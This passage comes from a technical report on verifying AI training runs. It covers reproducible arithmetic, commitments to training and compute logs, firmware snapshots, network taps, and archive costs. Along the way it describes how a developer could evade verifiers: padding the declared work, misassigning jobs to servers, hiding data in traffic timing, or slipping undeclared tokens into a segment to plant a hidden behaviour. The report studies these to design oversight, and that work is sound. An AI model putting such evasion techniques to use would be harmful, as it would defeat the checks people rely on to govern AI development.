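The third remedy is to make every chip do the arithmetic in the same order. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, to do this. In a matrix multiplication, each number in the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets the chip compute many of these sums at once, but it adds the terms within each sum in a fixed order.

In 2025, RepOps increased the training time of a model with about a billion parameters by 67 per cent on an NVIDIA A100 and by 374 per cent on a T4, a smaller chip. It supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one chip at a time. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues extended it to many chips and lower precision, and a verifier can now repeat a step on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors. This requires limiting all of them to what the least capable can do. For example, Apple chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero,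 so RepOps makes the others do the same.

Open-1B's software is still much slower than standard software, by a factor of 5.2 on six servers. Hashing the training state at every step added six seconds to a step of about 22 seconds, which brings the slowdown to nearly seven times. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of that added time by hashing on the AI chips. They also used 8-bit arithmetic in much of the model to save time, since their 16-bit version was 12.2 times slower than standard software on one server. The 8-bit arithmetic left Open-1B with a final training error of 2.6, about 0.2 higher than that of an ordinary 16-bit version. At 5.2 times the normal duration, the invented run would take about a year instead of 69 days.

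Repeating a calculation exactly on the same type of chip adds much less overhead. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed order of operations could slow the gradient calculation for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other, by up to 37.9 per cent in widely used software. They made the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times faster by rearranging the work so that parts of the chip spent less time waiting. They say that a fixed order usually slows the model's other operations only slightly. *DeepSeek-V4* claims "minimal performance overhead" for software that gives identical results from the first stage of training to everyday use, although this is the company's own assessment.

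Such software also benefits developers, because repeatable runs make faults easier to find. Qiang and colleagues say it is increasingly standard in industry. A verifier may therefore be able to replay large runs exactly while it can still get the same chips. But the high overhead of matching results across different chips remains a problem for records that must outlast the hardware.

### Reinforcement learning

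A developer can commit to reinforcement-learning data batch by batch, but the rounding problem is worse when a verifier tries to regenerate the model's attempts. A tiny difference in a probability can make the model choose another word, which may change everything it writes afterwards.

Text-generation software also makes replay harder because it processes requests in batches, and the arithmetic for one request can depend on the others in its batch. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that removing this dependence reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20 per cent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion parameters, but processed about 61.5 per cent less text in the same time. Another team later reduced that drop to about 34 per cent and extended the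 method to reinforcement learning.

Developers also tend to use one program to generate the attempts and another to train on them, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they use the same weights. The training update depends on the ratio between these probabilities. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) traces part of the mismatch to the way each program splits the model over its chips, and proposes a fixed order of addition that makes the two agree exactly. A developer that doesn't use such software should record the probability of every generated token, because the verifier needs it to recompute the update. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take only 80 gigabytes, at four bytes for each token and four for its probability.

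No such software helps with live websites or human judges, which the verifier can't rerun. Even a program on the developer's own machine can give a different result when rerun if it depends on the clock or stops at a time limit. The developer therefore has to save each request and the exact response, including errors and timeouts, along with the time and the tool's version.

The verifier can test whether some of the saved responses are genuine. For programs without outside connections, the developer can commit to a copy of the program and its files so that the verifier can rerun some of the calls. For an outside service, the verifier could ask the operator for the service's own logs.

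### Producing the record automatically

Engineers under pressure will forget to write down driver versions and manual changes, so the training system should record them itself. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for small models. A user submits a model, a dataset and settings, and the platform runs the training in a closed environment. It then hashes the input files, the finished model, the test scores and the logs, adds the settings and a description of the software environment, and signs the whole record with its own key.

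Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The test used one consumer graphics chip and varied only the number of passes through the data. A large developer would spend far longer hashing its files.

The signature is credible because the platform, not the user, controls the training. Vandendriessche and colleagues therefore don't let users run their own code, which could bypass or falsify the recording. The prototype supports only a few standard tasks in one software framework, TensorFlow. The developer of a large language model writes much of its own code and usually controls its own machines, so an automatic record would be no harder for the developer to falsify than a handwritten one, though it would be more complete.

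### A checklist for the developer

Before training starts, commit to:

- the source code, the compiled program, and the compiler's version and options
- copies of the libraries, drivers and firmware, and the exact model of chip
- the full schedule of settings, including any rule for skipping updates
- the random seeds and the method of generating random numbers
- the number formats and the order of additions, both within a chip and between chips
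- the permitted differences, if the replay will not be exact.

At every committed checkpoint, add:

- the state of each random-number generator and the position in the data
- the number of chips and how the model and batches were split over them
- any change in the software or hardware since the previous checkpoint.

Log these events when they happen, with the step number and the time:

- crashes and restarts, with the checkpoint used and the steps repeated
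- skipped updates and rollbacks, with the digests of abandoned steps
- manual changes, with the old value, the new value and the person responsible
- merged models, with every parent and its share.

For reinforcement learning, also save:

- the tasks, the generated tokens and their probabilities, and the version of the weights that produced them
- the scores, and the program, model or person that gave them
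- every request to a tool or outside service, with the exact response.

The developer should then test the record while the original chips are still running. A team that did not work on the training should take the archive and try to replay one segment, without help, on other machines of the same type. If the result does not match, the developer should find out what was missing and add it to the record for the rest of the run.

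## Committing the compute logs

To find a training run that the developer left out of its record, a verifier needs a record organised by chip, because it can count chips from the outside but not training runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, that AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space, whereas data and algorithms take up very little.

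The compute log has to cover every chip in every period, including the periods when it did nothing. An entry for one chip on one day of the invented run might contain:

```
chip         serial number 0048213, building 3, rack 112
job          run 17, with the root of its last committed checkpoint
start, end   4 March 00:00, 5 March 00:00
operations   3.5 × 10^19
energy       17 kWh
traffic      bytes sent and received
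```

An inspector can use the serial number to find the chip. The times give the chip-hours, and the job field links the entry to a training transcript. The verifier can measure or estimate the last three items by other means, so a developer that invents an entry must make it match an electricity meter as well as the rest of the log.

### Does the declared work fill the time?

Compute accounting depends on an estimate of how much chip time the declared work should have taken. In the simplest of three versions that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier assumes that the developer used its chips efficiently and calculates

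explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on useful work. It is always below 100 per cent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The declared operations come from the training transcripts, which the verifier must check separately.

The invented run kept 50,000 chips busy for six million seconds, or 83.3 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the figure Shavit uses for NVIDIA's H100. The effective speed of 4 × 10^14 is then a utilisation of 40 per cent, and the declared work explains

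1.2 × 10^26 / (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.4) = 83.3 million chip-hours,

which is all of them.

The verifier doesn't know that the developer's utilisation was 40 per cent. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the software. If the verifier assumes 42 per cent, nearly 5 per cent of an honest developer's chip-hours are unexplained. If it assumes 50 per cent, which developers commonly reach in training, 20 per cent are unexplained.

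Assuming too low a utilisation is worse. If the verifier accepts 40 per cent and the developer secretly reaches 50, the developer finishes the declared work in four-fifths of the time and has 16.7 million chip-hours left, enough for another 3 × 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice, and offering technical help to honest developers that fall short of it.

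### A secret run in the last 5 per cent

Suppose the verifier accepts a log with 5 per cent of the chip-hours unexplained. In the invented run, that is 2,500 chips for 69 days, or 6 × 10^24 operations. By the usual rule of thumb, this is enough to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. It is ten times the computation used to train Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and nearly two-thirds of the estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If the developer left the same number of chips unexplained for a year, it would have enough computation for three models like V4-Pro.

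The remainder also grows with the number of chips. If a country has a million chips, 5 per cent is 50,000, enough to repeat the entire invented run in secret every 69 days.

To rule out a secret run of 10^25 operations spread over a year, the verifier would have to account for all but 1.6 per cent of the work done by the 50,000 chips. That is probably unrealistic. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. They conclude that measurements from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small amount of undeclared computing.

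### Measuring power, and padding the declared work

The verifier could estimate the operations from the electricity the chips used:

operations = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt

where P is the power in watts and e is the number of operations per joule. The power is easy to measure, but e depends on the kind of calculation, the temperature, the clock speed and even the wear on the chip.

This method counts every operation the hardware carries out, including repeats. Training software often recalculates intermediate results to avoid storing them. Recalculating all of them once raises the rule of thumb from six operations per parameter per token to eight. A developer that claimed to recalculate them but didn't could hide a quarter of its operations, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the rules cap the ratio of hardware operations to useful ones.

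A developer can also hide work by declaring a false assignment of jobs to servers that still fits the power readings. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer declares that it ran 100 operations of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. It actually runs B on the first and A on the second, which gives it 100 extra operations of each job. The verifier can prevent this by requiring an efficient assignment of jobs to servers.

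In a third version of compute accounting, the verifier works out how the power or traffic of a declared job should rise and fall over time, and counts only the chip-hours that fit that pattern. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to squeeze the declared job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern.

All three versions fail if the developer exaggerates the declared work. It could list the same job twice or submit code padded with calculations it never ran. It could also declare that a large model answered a batch of questions when a small one had predicted the answers. The verifier can search for duplicates and ask for the large model's intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues consider padded code the hardest to detect. Non-AI jobs, such as weather simulations, need separate checks.

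### A tree that adds up

The developer can commit to the total as well as the entries by storing sums in the Merkle tree, an idea that Crosby and Wallach developed for event logs. Take four chips that worked v₀ to v₃ hours in a day:

```
leaf i   Li = H(0x00 ‖ ri ‖ vi ‖ entry i)

node A   a = v0 + v1     A = H(0x01 ‖ v0 ‖ L0 ‖ v1 ‖ L1)
node B   b = v2 + v3     B = H(0x01 ‖ v2 ‖ L2 ‖ v3 ‖ L3)
root     t = a + b       R = H(0x01 ‖ a ‖ A ‖ b ‖ B)
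```

The developer gives the verifier the total t and the root R. To open chip 1, it reveals the entry with its salt and hours, as well as v₀, L₀, b and B. The verifier recomputes the digests up to R as before, adds up the hours at each step, and checks whether the total equals t.

Each node has to hash both of its children's sums separately. Suppose it hashed only their total:

A = H(0x01 ‖ (v₀ + v₁) ‖ L₀ ‖ L₁)

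Suppose chip 0 worked 24 hours and chip 1 worked 20, but the developer enters a total of 24, omitting 20 hours. If the verifier opens chip 0, the developer shows 24 hours and claims that chip 1 worked none. If the verifier opens chip 1, the developer shows 20 hours and claims that chip 0 worked 4. Both answers fit the same digest. When both sums are in the hash, the developer must commit to one number for each chip before it knows which chip the verifier will open.

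The developer could still enter 0 for chip 1 in node A while the leaf underneath records 20. Only someone who opens chip 1 would notice, so the verifier must open leaves at random. Because no chip can work more than 24 hours a day, a developer that wants to hide 5 per cent of its possible chip-hours must put false sums above at least 5 per cent of the leaves. Opening 45 random leaves would then give the verifier a 90 per cent chance of exposing it. The verifier must also reject negative numbers, which a developer could use to cancel real hours, and any sum that exceeds the hours the chips below it could have worked.

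With one leaf per chip per day, the hypothetical run has about 3.5 million leaves. A proof has up to 22 levels, each with a digest and an 8-byte sum, so it takes at most 880 bytes. Nodes can carry totals for operations and energy in the same way, and the verifier can compare the energy total with the site's electricity meter.

Each proof reveals the hours of a neighbouring chip and of larger and larger groups of chips. If that reveals too much, the developer can replace the visible sums with Pedersen commitments, which anyone can combine into a commitment to the total without learning the parts. The developer must then also prove that none of the hidden numbers is negative.

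### Entries from the developer's scheduler

The easiest source of entries is the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. It already records most of what a compute log needs, since the industry bills by the chip-hour. But the developer controls the scheduler and can make it record anything.

Committing to such a log every night is still useful, because the developer can't later rewrite an entry that a meter reading or a witness contradicts. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees use a supervised computer to read the declarations about their own work. An engineer who spent March working on chips that the log lists as idle would notice the discrepancy. The verifier would take a digest from that computer to confirm that the employees saw the same declarations it had received.

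Many people could be in that position. OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini report lists 1,254. But a state could restrict a secret run to a small, loyal team, and Baker and colleagues expect developers to need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company keeps the scheduler's records, so both companies would have to lie to hide a training run. A government could order them to do so.

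### Entries from the chip

In Shavit's 2023 design, the entries come from the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. It would work as follows:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly stops the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage.
2. It hashes the copy and keeps the digest where only the firmware can write, or sends it to the verifier's server.
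3. Inspectors later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the digests.
4. For every digest, the developer has to produce a training transcript that leads to those weights.

The snapshots must be taken at random times because the developer could otherwise load harmless weights just before each one. One chip holds only part of the model, but that part contains millions of weights or more. Shavit considers it plausible that a developer would find it very hard to invent a different training history that led to exactly those weights.

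Shavit calculates how many chips s the inspectors must examine in each monitoring period:

```
               log(1 − p)                   Tm
s  ≥  ─────────────────────────────────  ×  ──
      log(1 − (H/aTC)(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))       T
```

Here p is the desired probability of detection, H the number of operations in the run, a the number of operations a chip can do in a day, T the length of the run in days, C the number of chips the developer owns, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and Tm the length of the monitoring period in days. The run needs H/(aT) chips, so H/(aTC) is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that the chip saved at least one snapshot during the monitoring period.

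One of Shavit's examples is a developer with 100,000 H100 chips and a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations. If the developer spreads the run over a year, it needs 314 chips, so a random chip has a 0.314 per cent chance of having taken part. At 0.1 snapshots a day, 95 per cent of those chips will have saved one within 30 days. Each inspection therefore has a 0.298 per cent chance of success, and the chance that 771 inspections all fail is

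(1 − 0.00298)^771 ≈ 0.1

So 771 inspections a year, or about 63 every 30 days, detect the run with a probability of 90 per cent.

This guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H operations. If H is the legal limit, snapshots from the first H operations don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. To catch smaller violations, a verifier has to set H lower and inspect more chips. However, Shavit assumes that the developer uses every chip at its peak speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, the developer would need 785 chips, and 308 inspections a year would be enough.

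Random inspection could find the secret run that compute accounting missed. If 2,500 of the 50,000 chips in the invented run were training an undeclared model, 48 inspections would have a 90 per cent chance of finding a snapshot of it. Even worldwide monitoring looks manageable. Shavit estimates that catching runs of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. This would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

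The snapshots would slow training down. If each of 50,000 chips took 0.1 snapshots a day, some chip would stop every 17 seconds, and the others might have to wait for it. If they did, the run would take 0.6 per cent longer with stops of a tenth of a second, or 6 per cent longer with stops of a full second.

The firmware has to identify which part of the memory holds the weights, and it can't easily distinguish training from other workloads, such as a climate simulation. Until someone solves these problems, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. The chipmaker writes the firmware, so it could collude with the developer and add a way to switch off the snapshots. A state could also attack the hardware directly. Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the physical damage that most such attacks cause.

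Chipmakers have since built some of the parts. Baker and colleagues report that NVIDIA, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have produced or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which runs programs inside a trusted execution environment. Aguirre and Millet's prototype ties a finished model to its code and data but does not take snapshots at random moments. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed finding where a job keeps its model and data, when the developer may be disguising them, as an open problem.

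They also doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Replacing 4 million H100 chips because of a hardware flaw would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

Baker and colleagues add a safeguard against missing entries. The chip signs a certificate for every job and keeps a count that can only go up. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the count together with that number so that the developer can't reuse an old reply. If the chip has issued 412 certificates and the developer hands over 411, the verifier knows that one is missing.

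### Entries from the network

Network taps are separate devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges already use them, and according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store its trading traffic. The draft's author, Naci Cankaya, wants to put taps on the cables that connect AI servers to the outside:

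1. A glass splitter copies the light in the cable. The tap hashes the data in fixed groups, without interpreting them, and sends the digests to the verifier.
2. Another splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends. The developer recomputes the digests to make sure that the tap is not leaking its secrets.
3. The developer keeps the plain data and writes a list of what they are, for example that a certain range of digests covers the answer to a customer's request.
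4. At any later time, the verifier picks digests at random. The developer has to feed the matching data into isolated computers inside its own data centre, which rerun the work and check it against the rules.

If the developer can't produce data that match a digest, it fails the challenge outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides investigate. The developer, the verifier and a third party each supply one of the isolated computers, and no result leaves the room unless the computers agree.

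The developer could falsify the traffic record only by taking over the taps or sending data around them through a hidden cable or radio. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway device that does not require a processor both sides trust. The device also removes messages that a developer might hide in the timing of the data or in unused parts of packet headers, which hashing alone would not reveal.

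Predictable traffic needs a salt, like any other guessable data. But a tap that chose its own salts could use them to covertly send secrets to the verifier. The gateway device generates some of its random numbers with coin-flip protocols, in which both sides contribute and neither can control the result. These protocols could also supply the salts.

Random challenges work best against large, fast transfers. Suppose the invented data centre sends out 10 gigabytes a second, and the developer tries to smuggle out a secret 2 TB model disguised as answers to customers. If the transfer takes a day, the model makes up 0.23 per cent of that day's traffic, and at least one of 1,000 random challenges will hit it with a probability of 90 per cent. If the developer spreads the transfer over 69 days, the verifier needs about 69,000 challenges for the same probability. According to the draft, automatic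 screening should handle millions of jobs a day, so that many challenges may be feasible, but the developer has to store the traffic until the verifier issues them.

Training is harder to monitor with network taps than everyday use is. A few hundred chips can answer customers' questions on their own, and taps around them capture every question and answer. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange gradients, so the taps must either surround the whole cluster and miss those exchanges or sit on much faster internal cables. Baker and colleagues consider taps on the connections between individual chips very difficult to build. They also say it is an unsolved problem to tell from captured traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared code.

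If the taps are only at the cluster's edge, a developer could therefore train a secret model and leave it inside. The draft suggests filling the chips' memory with random data, which would overwrite anything hidden there, and then asking for random pieces of that data back. This would take tens of minutes for a group of servers, and hours if it also covered their disks.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Some parts of the design still need testing. For example, splitters may not leave enough light for reliable copying on the fastest cables.

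| Source of the entries | Who could falsify them | What they miss even if genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's scheduler | The developer alone, or with its cloud company | Work that the developer ran outside the scheduler |
| Chip firmware | The chipmaker, or a state that can tamper with chips unnoticed | Exempted chips and runs that fall between snapshots |
| Network taps | Someone who takes over the taps or bypasses them | Work whose results never leave the cluster |

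### Chips the verifier does not know about

All three sources cover only chips that the verifier knows about, so none of them would detect a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues observe that a developer will choose the violation it is least likely to be caught in, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. Making the logs more precise does not help once hidden chips are the easier way to cheat.

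About 800 chips running at the speed of the invented run could do 10^25 operations in a year. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, so a developer would have to divert only about one in 5,000 of the chips shipped that year.

Shavit's plan to track chips from the factory onwards relies on a directory of who owns each one. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so monitors could count the chips as they left the production line. After that, each owner would have to report every sale, and the last known holder would be responsible for any chip that went missing. The inspectors who read the snapshots would also check that the chips were where the directory listed them.

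The verifier depends on other evidence to find chips that have already escaped tracking. Satellite images can show cooling equipment and construction work, and suppliers know where they delivered electrical transformers. Builders, maintenance staff and accountants can report what they know. A developer could split a secret training run among many small sites, which would make it harder to detect by satellite but would involve more people.

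Chips sold before the directory existed are the largest gap. Baker and colleagues think that monitors could trace many of them afterwards, but Shavit expects that governments will never find some of them. Developers might also train large models on consumer graphics cards, though considerably more slowly. Shavit concludes that this untracked computing limits how small a training run any such system can detect.

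## Choosing the granularity and paying for the storage

A 32-byte digest can cover any amount of data, but a verifier can only test data that the developer has kept. Digests cost almost nothing to store, while checkpoints are expensive because one training state of the hypothetical run takes 12 TB and the developer may want to keep thousands.

### What ten years of storage costs

The table below prices the main parts of the record on tape, on disk and in the cloud. One petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

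The tape and disk prices come from Qualstar, which sells tape libraries. It puts the "fully loaded" cost, which normally includes equipment, running costs and replacement media, at $7 to $15 per TB a year for tape and $60 to $150 for disk. The cloud price is $0.99 per TB a month, or $119 over ten years, for Deep Archive, the cheapest class in AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes*. The table assumes two copies of everything, but it counts the cloud price only once because AWS already stores the data redundantly at physically separate sites.

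| Part of the record | Size | Tape | Disk | Archival cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 roots held by the verifier | 32 KB | Under 1 cent | Under 1 cent | Under 1 cent |
| Leaf digests | 0.8 TB | $110–240 | $960–2,400 | $95 |
| Chip logs | 0.5 TB | $70–150 | $600–1,500 | $60 |
| Token sequences | 80 TB | $11,000–24,000 | $96,000–240,000 | $9,500 |
| Source documents as plain text | About 80 TB | $11,000–24,000 | $96,000–240,000 | $9,500 |
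| 1,000 checkpoints, 16-bit weights only | 2 PB | $280,000–600,000 | $2.4–6 million | $240,000 |
| 1,000 full training states | 12 PB | $1.7–3.6 million | $14–36 million | $1.4 million |
| Raw traffic on one 100 Gb/s link | 75 PB | $11–23 million | $90–225 million | $8.9 million |

The leaf digests cover 20 billion documents, 2.5 billion sequences and the tiles of 1,000 training states. The size of the chip logs is based on an assumed 100 bytes per chip per minute. If the developer logged every second instead, the logs would grow to 30 TB, which would still cost only about $3,600 to store in the cloud.

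At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run's 83.3 million chip-hours cost $167 million. Keeping 1,000 full training states on tape or in the cloud for ten years would add 1 to 2 per cent to that. The percentage could be much lower for the most expensive models. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* cites a projection that training a frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

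Qualstar's disk price is for data that must be available within milliseconds, so it probably overstates the cost of an archive. The drives alone are much cheaper. According to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*, a 30 TB hard drive cost $1,216 in August 2026. Keeping two copies of 12 PB for ten years, with every drive replaced once, would take 1,600 drives, or $1.9 million. The same number of 30 TB tapes would cost $424,000 at the $265 per tape listed in BackupWorks' *Tape Media*, so most of the tape price in the table is for things other than tapes.

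These prices could change a lot in ten years. The 30 TB drive cost only $495 a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware reports that Seagate and Western Digital have sold all the large-capacity drives they will make through 2027. Buyers without a long-term contract were paying 30 to 40 per cent more than contract prices. *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reports that NetApp raised the prices of its disk-based systems by up to 40 per cent from the end of October. Tape may become easier to buy, since Fujifilm plans to make five times as much by fiscal 2028, according to TechRadar's *Magnetic tape storage is seeing a second lease of life*. AWS charges by the month, and its price list does not fix the rate for a decade.

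The cloud price also depends on how the developer packs the data. AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page lists a charge for 40 KB of metadata on every archived object, 8 KB of it at the much higher rate for ordinary storage. If the developer archived each 32 KB sequence as a separate object, the monthly bill for the sequences would rise from $79 to about $620. The developer should therefore pack many leaves into each large file and keep an index of where each one starts.

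Retrieving 12 PB from Deep Archive costs about $30,000 extra at the slowest speed. AWS also charges its ordinary storage rate for the temporary copy, up to about $280,000 a month. IBM offers storage with retrieval included for $10 per TB a month to customers with at least 2 PB. At that price, 12 PB would cost $14.4 million over ten years, ten times as much as storing it in Deep Archive.

### Raw traffic is too large to keep

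Network taps produce far more data than training does. A 100 Gb/s link, fully used for 69 days, carries 75 PB, so 1,000 such links carry 75 exabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Tape companies ship 160 exabytes of storage in 2025* gives the year's worldwide shipments of LTO, the standard tape format. That total is based on 2.5-to-1 compression, so the tapes hold about 64 exabytes of data that doesn't compress, which is less than the 1,000 links carry.

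A developer therefore can't store the traffic between its chips for years, but it can store the digests and keep the plain data only until the verifier has issued its challenges. If the data centre sends 10 gigabytes a second to the outside and the verifier has a week to choose what to challenge, the developer needs 6 PB of disk, about $245,000 worth of drives. It can reuse that space every week, but the verifier can then no longer ask about the deleted traffic.

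### Storage now or replay later

A developer that saves more training states makes a later check cheaper. Suppose it divides the run into N segments, and d of them are false, meaning that the committed end state does not follow from the committed start, data and code. The verifier picks n different segments at random and replays them. The chance that it misses every false one is

Pr[miss] = C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

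where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The table shows how many segments the verifier must replay for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment when 1 per cent are false. The storage price is for ten years in the archival cloud, and the replay price assumes that replaying a step costs as much as the original training.

| Segments | Steps in each | Storage | Storage cost | Segments to replay | Share of the run | Replay cost |
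|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.2 PB | $140,000 | 95 | 95% | $158 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 12 PB | $1.4 million | 258 | 26% | $43 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | 120 PB | $14 million | 294 | 2.9% | $4.9 million |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,200 PB | $143 million | 298 | 0.3% | $500,000 |

From 1,000 segments upwards, the number to replay barely changes. Each random pick has about a 1 per cent chance of hitting a false segment, so the chance that 299 picks all miss is about 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent. About 300 picks are therefore enough however many segments there are. Shorter segments take less compute to replay, so for large N, dividing the run into ten times as many segments cuts the replay to a tenth and multiplies the storage by ten.

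The total cost is roughly

aN + 300R / N

where a is the price of storing one state for ten years, $1,426 in the cloud, and R is the price of replaying the whole run, $167 million. The total is lowest when N = √(300R / a), or about 6,000 segments. Storage then costs $8.6 million and replay $8.1 million, together about 10 per cent of the cost of the run. But the developer always pays for the storage, while the replay happens only if somebody decides to check. If the chance of a check is one in ten, the best number falls to about 1,900. It would also fall if computing became cheaper in the meantime.

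Saving thousands of states need not slow the training down, because developers already save often to protect themselves from crashes. Epoch AI calculates the interval t that wastes the least time as

t = √( 2c / gλ )

where c is the time lost to each save, g the number of chips and λ the failure rate of one chip. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it estimates an interval of four minutes. It derives a failure rate of one per 50,000 chip-hours from Meta's records, so the invented run's 50,000 chips would have one failure an hour. At the 2 TB a second that Epoch AI gives for Meta's storage, saving 12 TB takes six seconds, and the best interval is about three and a half minutes. If each save stopped the training for the 200 seconds that Wan and colleagues measured on a smaller model, it would be 20 minutes. The developer would therefore write between 5,000 and 29,000 states during the run and overwrite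 nearly all of them.

A developer can also keep the checkpoints it uses to recover from failures in the memory of other chips, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini. It would then have to save separate checkpoints for the record, which would take extra time.

### When only one segment is false

If only one segment is false, d = 1 and the formula reduces to

Pr[miss] = (N − n) / N = 1 − n/N.

The chance of catching the false segment equals the fraction of the run that the verifier replays. A verifier that replays 294 of 10,000 segments catches it 2.9 per cent of the time. To catch it with 95 per cent probability, the verifier must replay 95 per cent of the run.

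Shorter segments still help, because each one holds less data. Suppose a developer wants to train on 20 billion undeclared tokens. If the run is divided into 1,000 segments, the tokens fit into one, and a verifier that replays 258 segments has a 26 per cent chance of finding it. If the run is divided into 10,000 segments, the tokens fill ten, and the verifier can get the same chance of finding at least one by replaying 294 segments, which takes about a ninth of the computation. But a developer that needs only 2 billion undeclared tokens, or even fewer to plant a hidden behaviour, can still fit them into one short segment and will probably escape a random sample.

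### Four ways to keep the record

The table compares four retention plans for a run with 10,000 committed segments. The sizes and prices cover only the training states and digests, because storing the data and logs costs little under any plan.

| Plan | Stored | Ten years in the cloud | What a verifier can check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every committed state | 120 PB | $14 million | Any segment |
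| Keep every hundredth state and all digests | 1.2 PB | $140,000 | Any segment, if exact replay still works |
| Draw a sample at once and delete the rest | About 7 PB | $860,000 | The drawn segments |
| Keep only digests | Under 1 TB | About $100 | Files that survive somewhere else |

Keeping every state is the safest plan because it doesn't depend on a particular method of checking. Years later, the verifier can replay any segment on different chips and allow for small rounding differences, or test how the model behaved at any point in the run.

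If only every hundredth state is stored, the verifier can recompute a missing one from the last stored state before it. This takes up to 1 per cent of the run's computation, which costs about $1.7 million. The recomputation must match the original bit for bit, so if the original chips are gone and no other hardware reproduces their arithmetic, the digests of the 9,900 unstored states lose most of their value.

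This plan also gives a dishonest developer a reason to concentrate its cheating in one place. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 segments are false. If they are scattered at random, the verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one by replaying three of the 100 stretches between stored states. If they are all in the same stretch, that chance falls to 3 per cent. If every state were stored, the verifier could replay 294 individual segments chosen at random and have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one, however they were arranged.

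If a developer keeps only digests, a verifier can't replay training but can still authenticate files from other sources. If an employee kept a copy of a checkpoint, or the finished model is public, the verifier can use the developer's digests and salts to check whether that file was in the record. If the developer also kept the data, code and random seeds, a verifier could in principle repeat the whole run from the start for $167 million.

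### Drawing the sample at once

*SciCheck* shows how a developer can delete most of its checkpoints within hours and still face a random check. The developer divides a training run into segments of 50 steps and records each segment's starting checkpoint, list of batches and final weights. At the end of every epoch, or pass through the data, the developer hashes these records into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A random number generated after that, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, determines which segments to keep, and the developer deletes the rest.

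The verifier reruns each selected segment and calculates

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the starting weights, w′ the committed final weights and ŵ the final weights that the verifier gets. The error e is the distance between the two results, relative to how far the weights moved. The verifier accepts the segment if e is below a limit that it sets by rerunning segments of its own training. If the scientist never computed the segment and submitted the same weights for start and end, e is 1.

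The researchers trained small models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Deleting unselected checkpoints after each epoch reduced peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17. For one model with about 300,000 parameters, peak storage fell from 2.3 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. The researchers then faked the last part of some runs and checked ten segments of each. If a share s of the segments is fake, a run should pass with probability at most (1 − s)^10. When s is 10 per cent, that limit is 35 per cent, and in the experiments between 31 and 49 per cent of such runs passed. When 30 per cent of the run was fake, 2 to 4 per cent passed, and when half was fake, none did. Catching 95 per cent of runs that are 10 per cent fake would require checking 29 segments.

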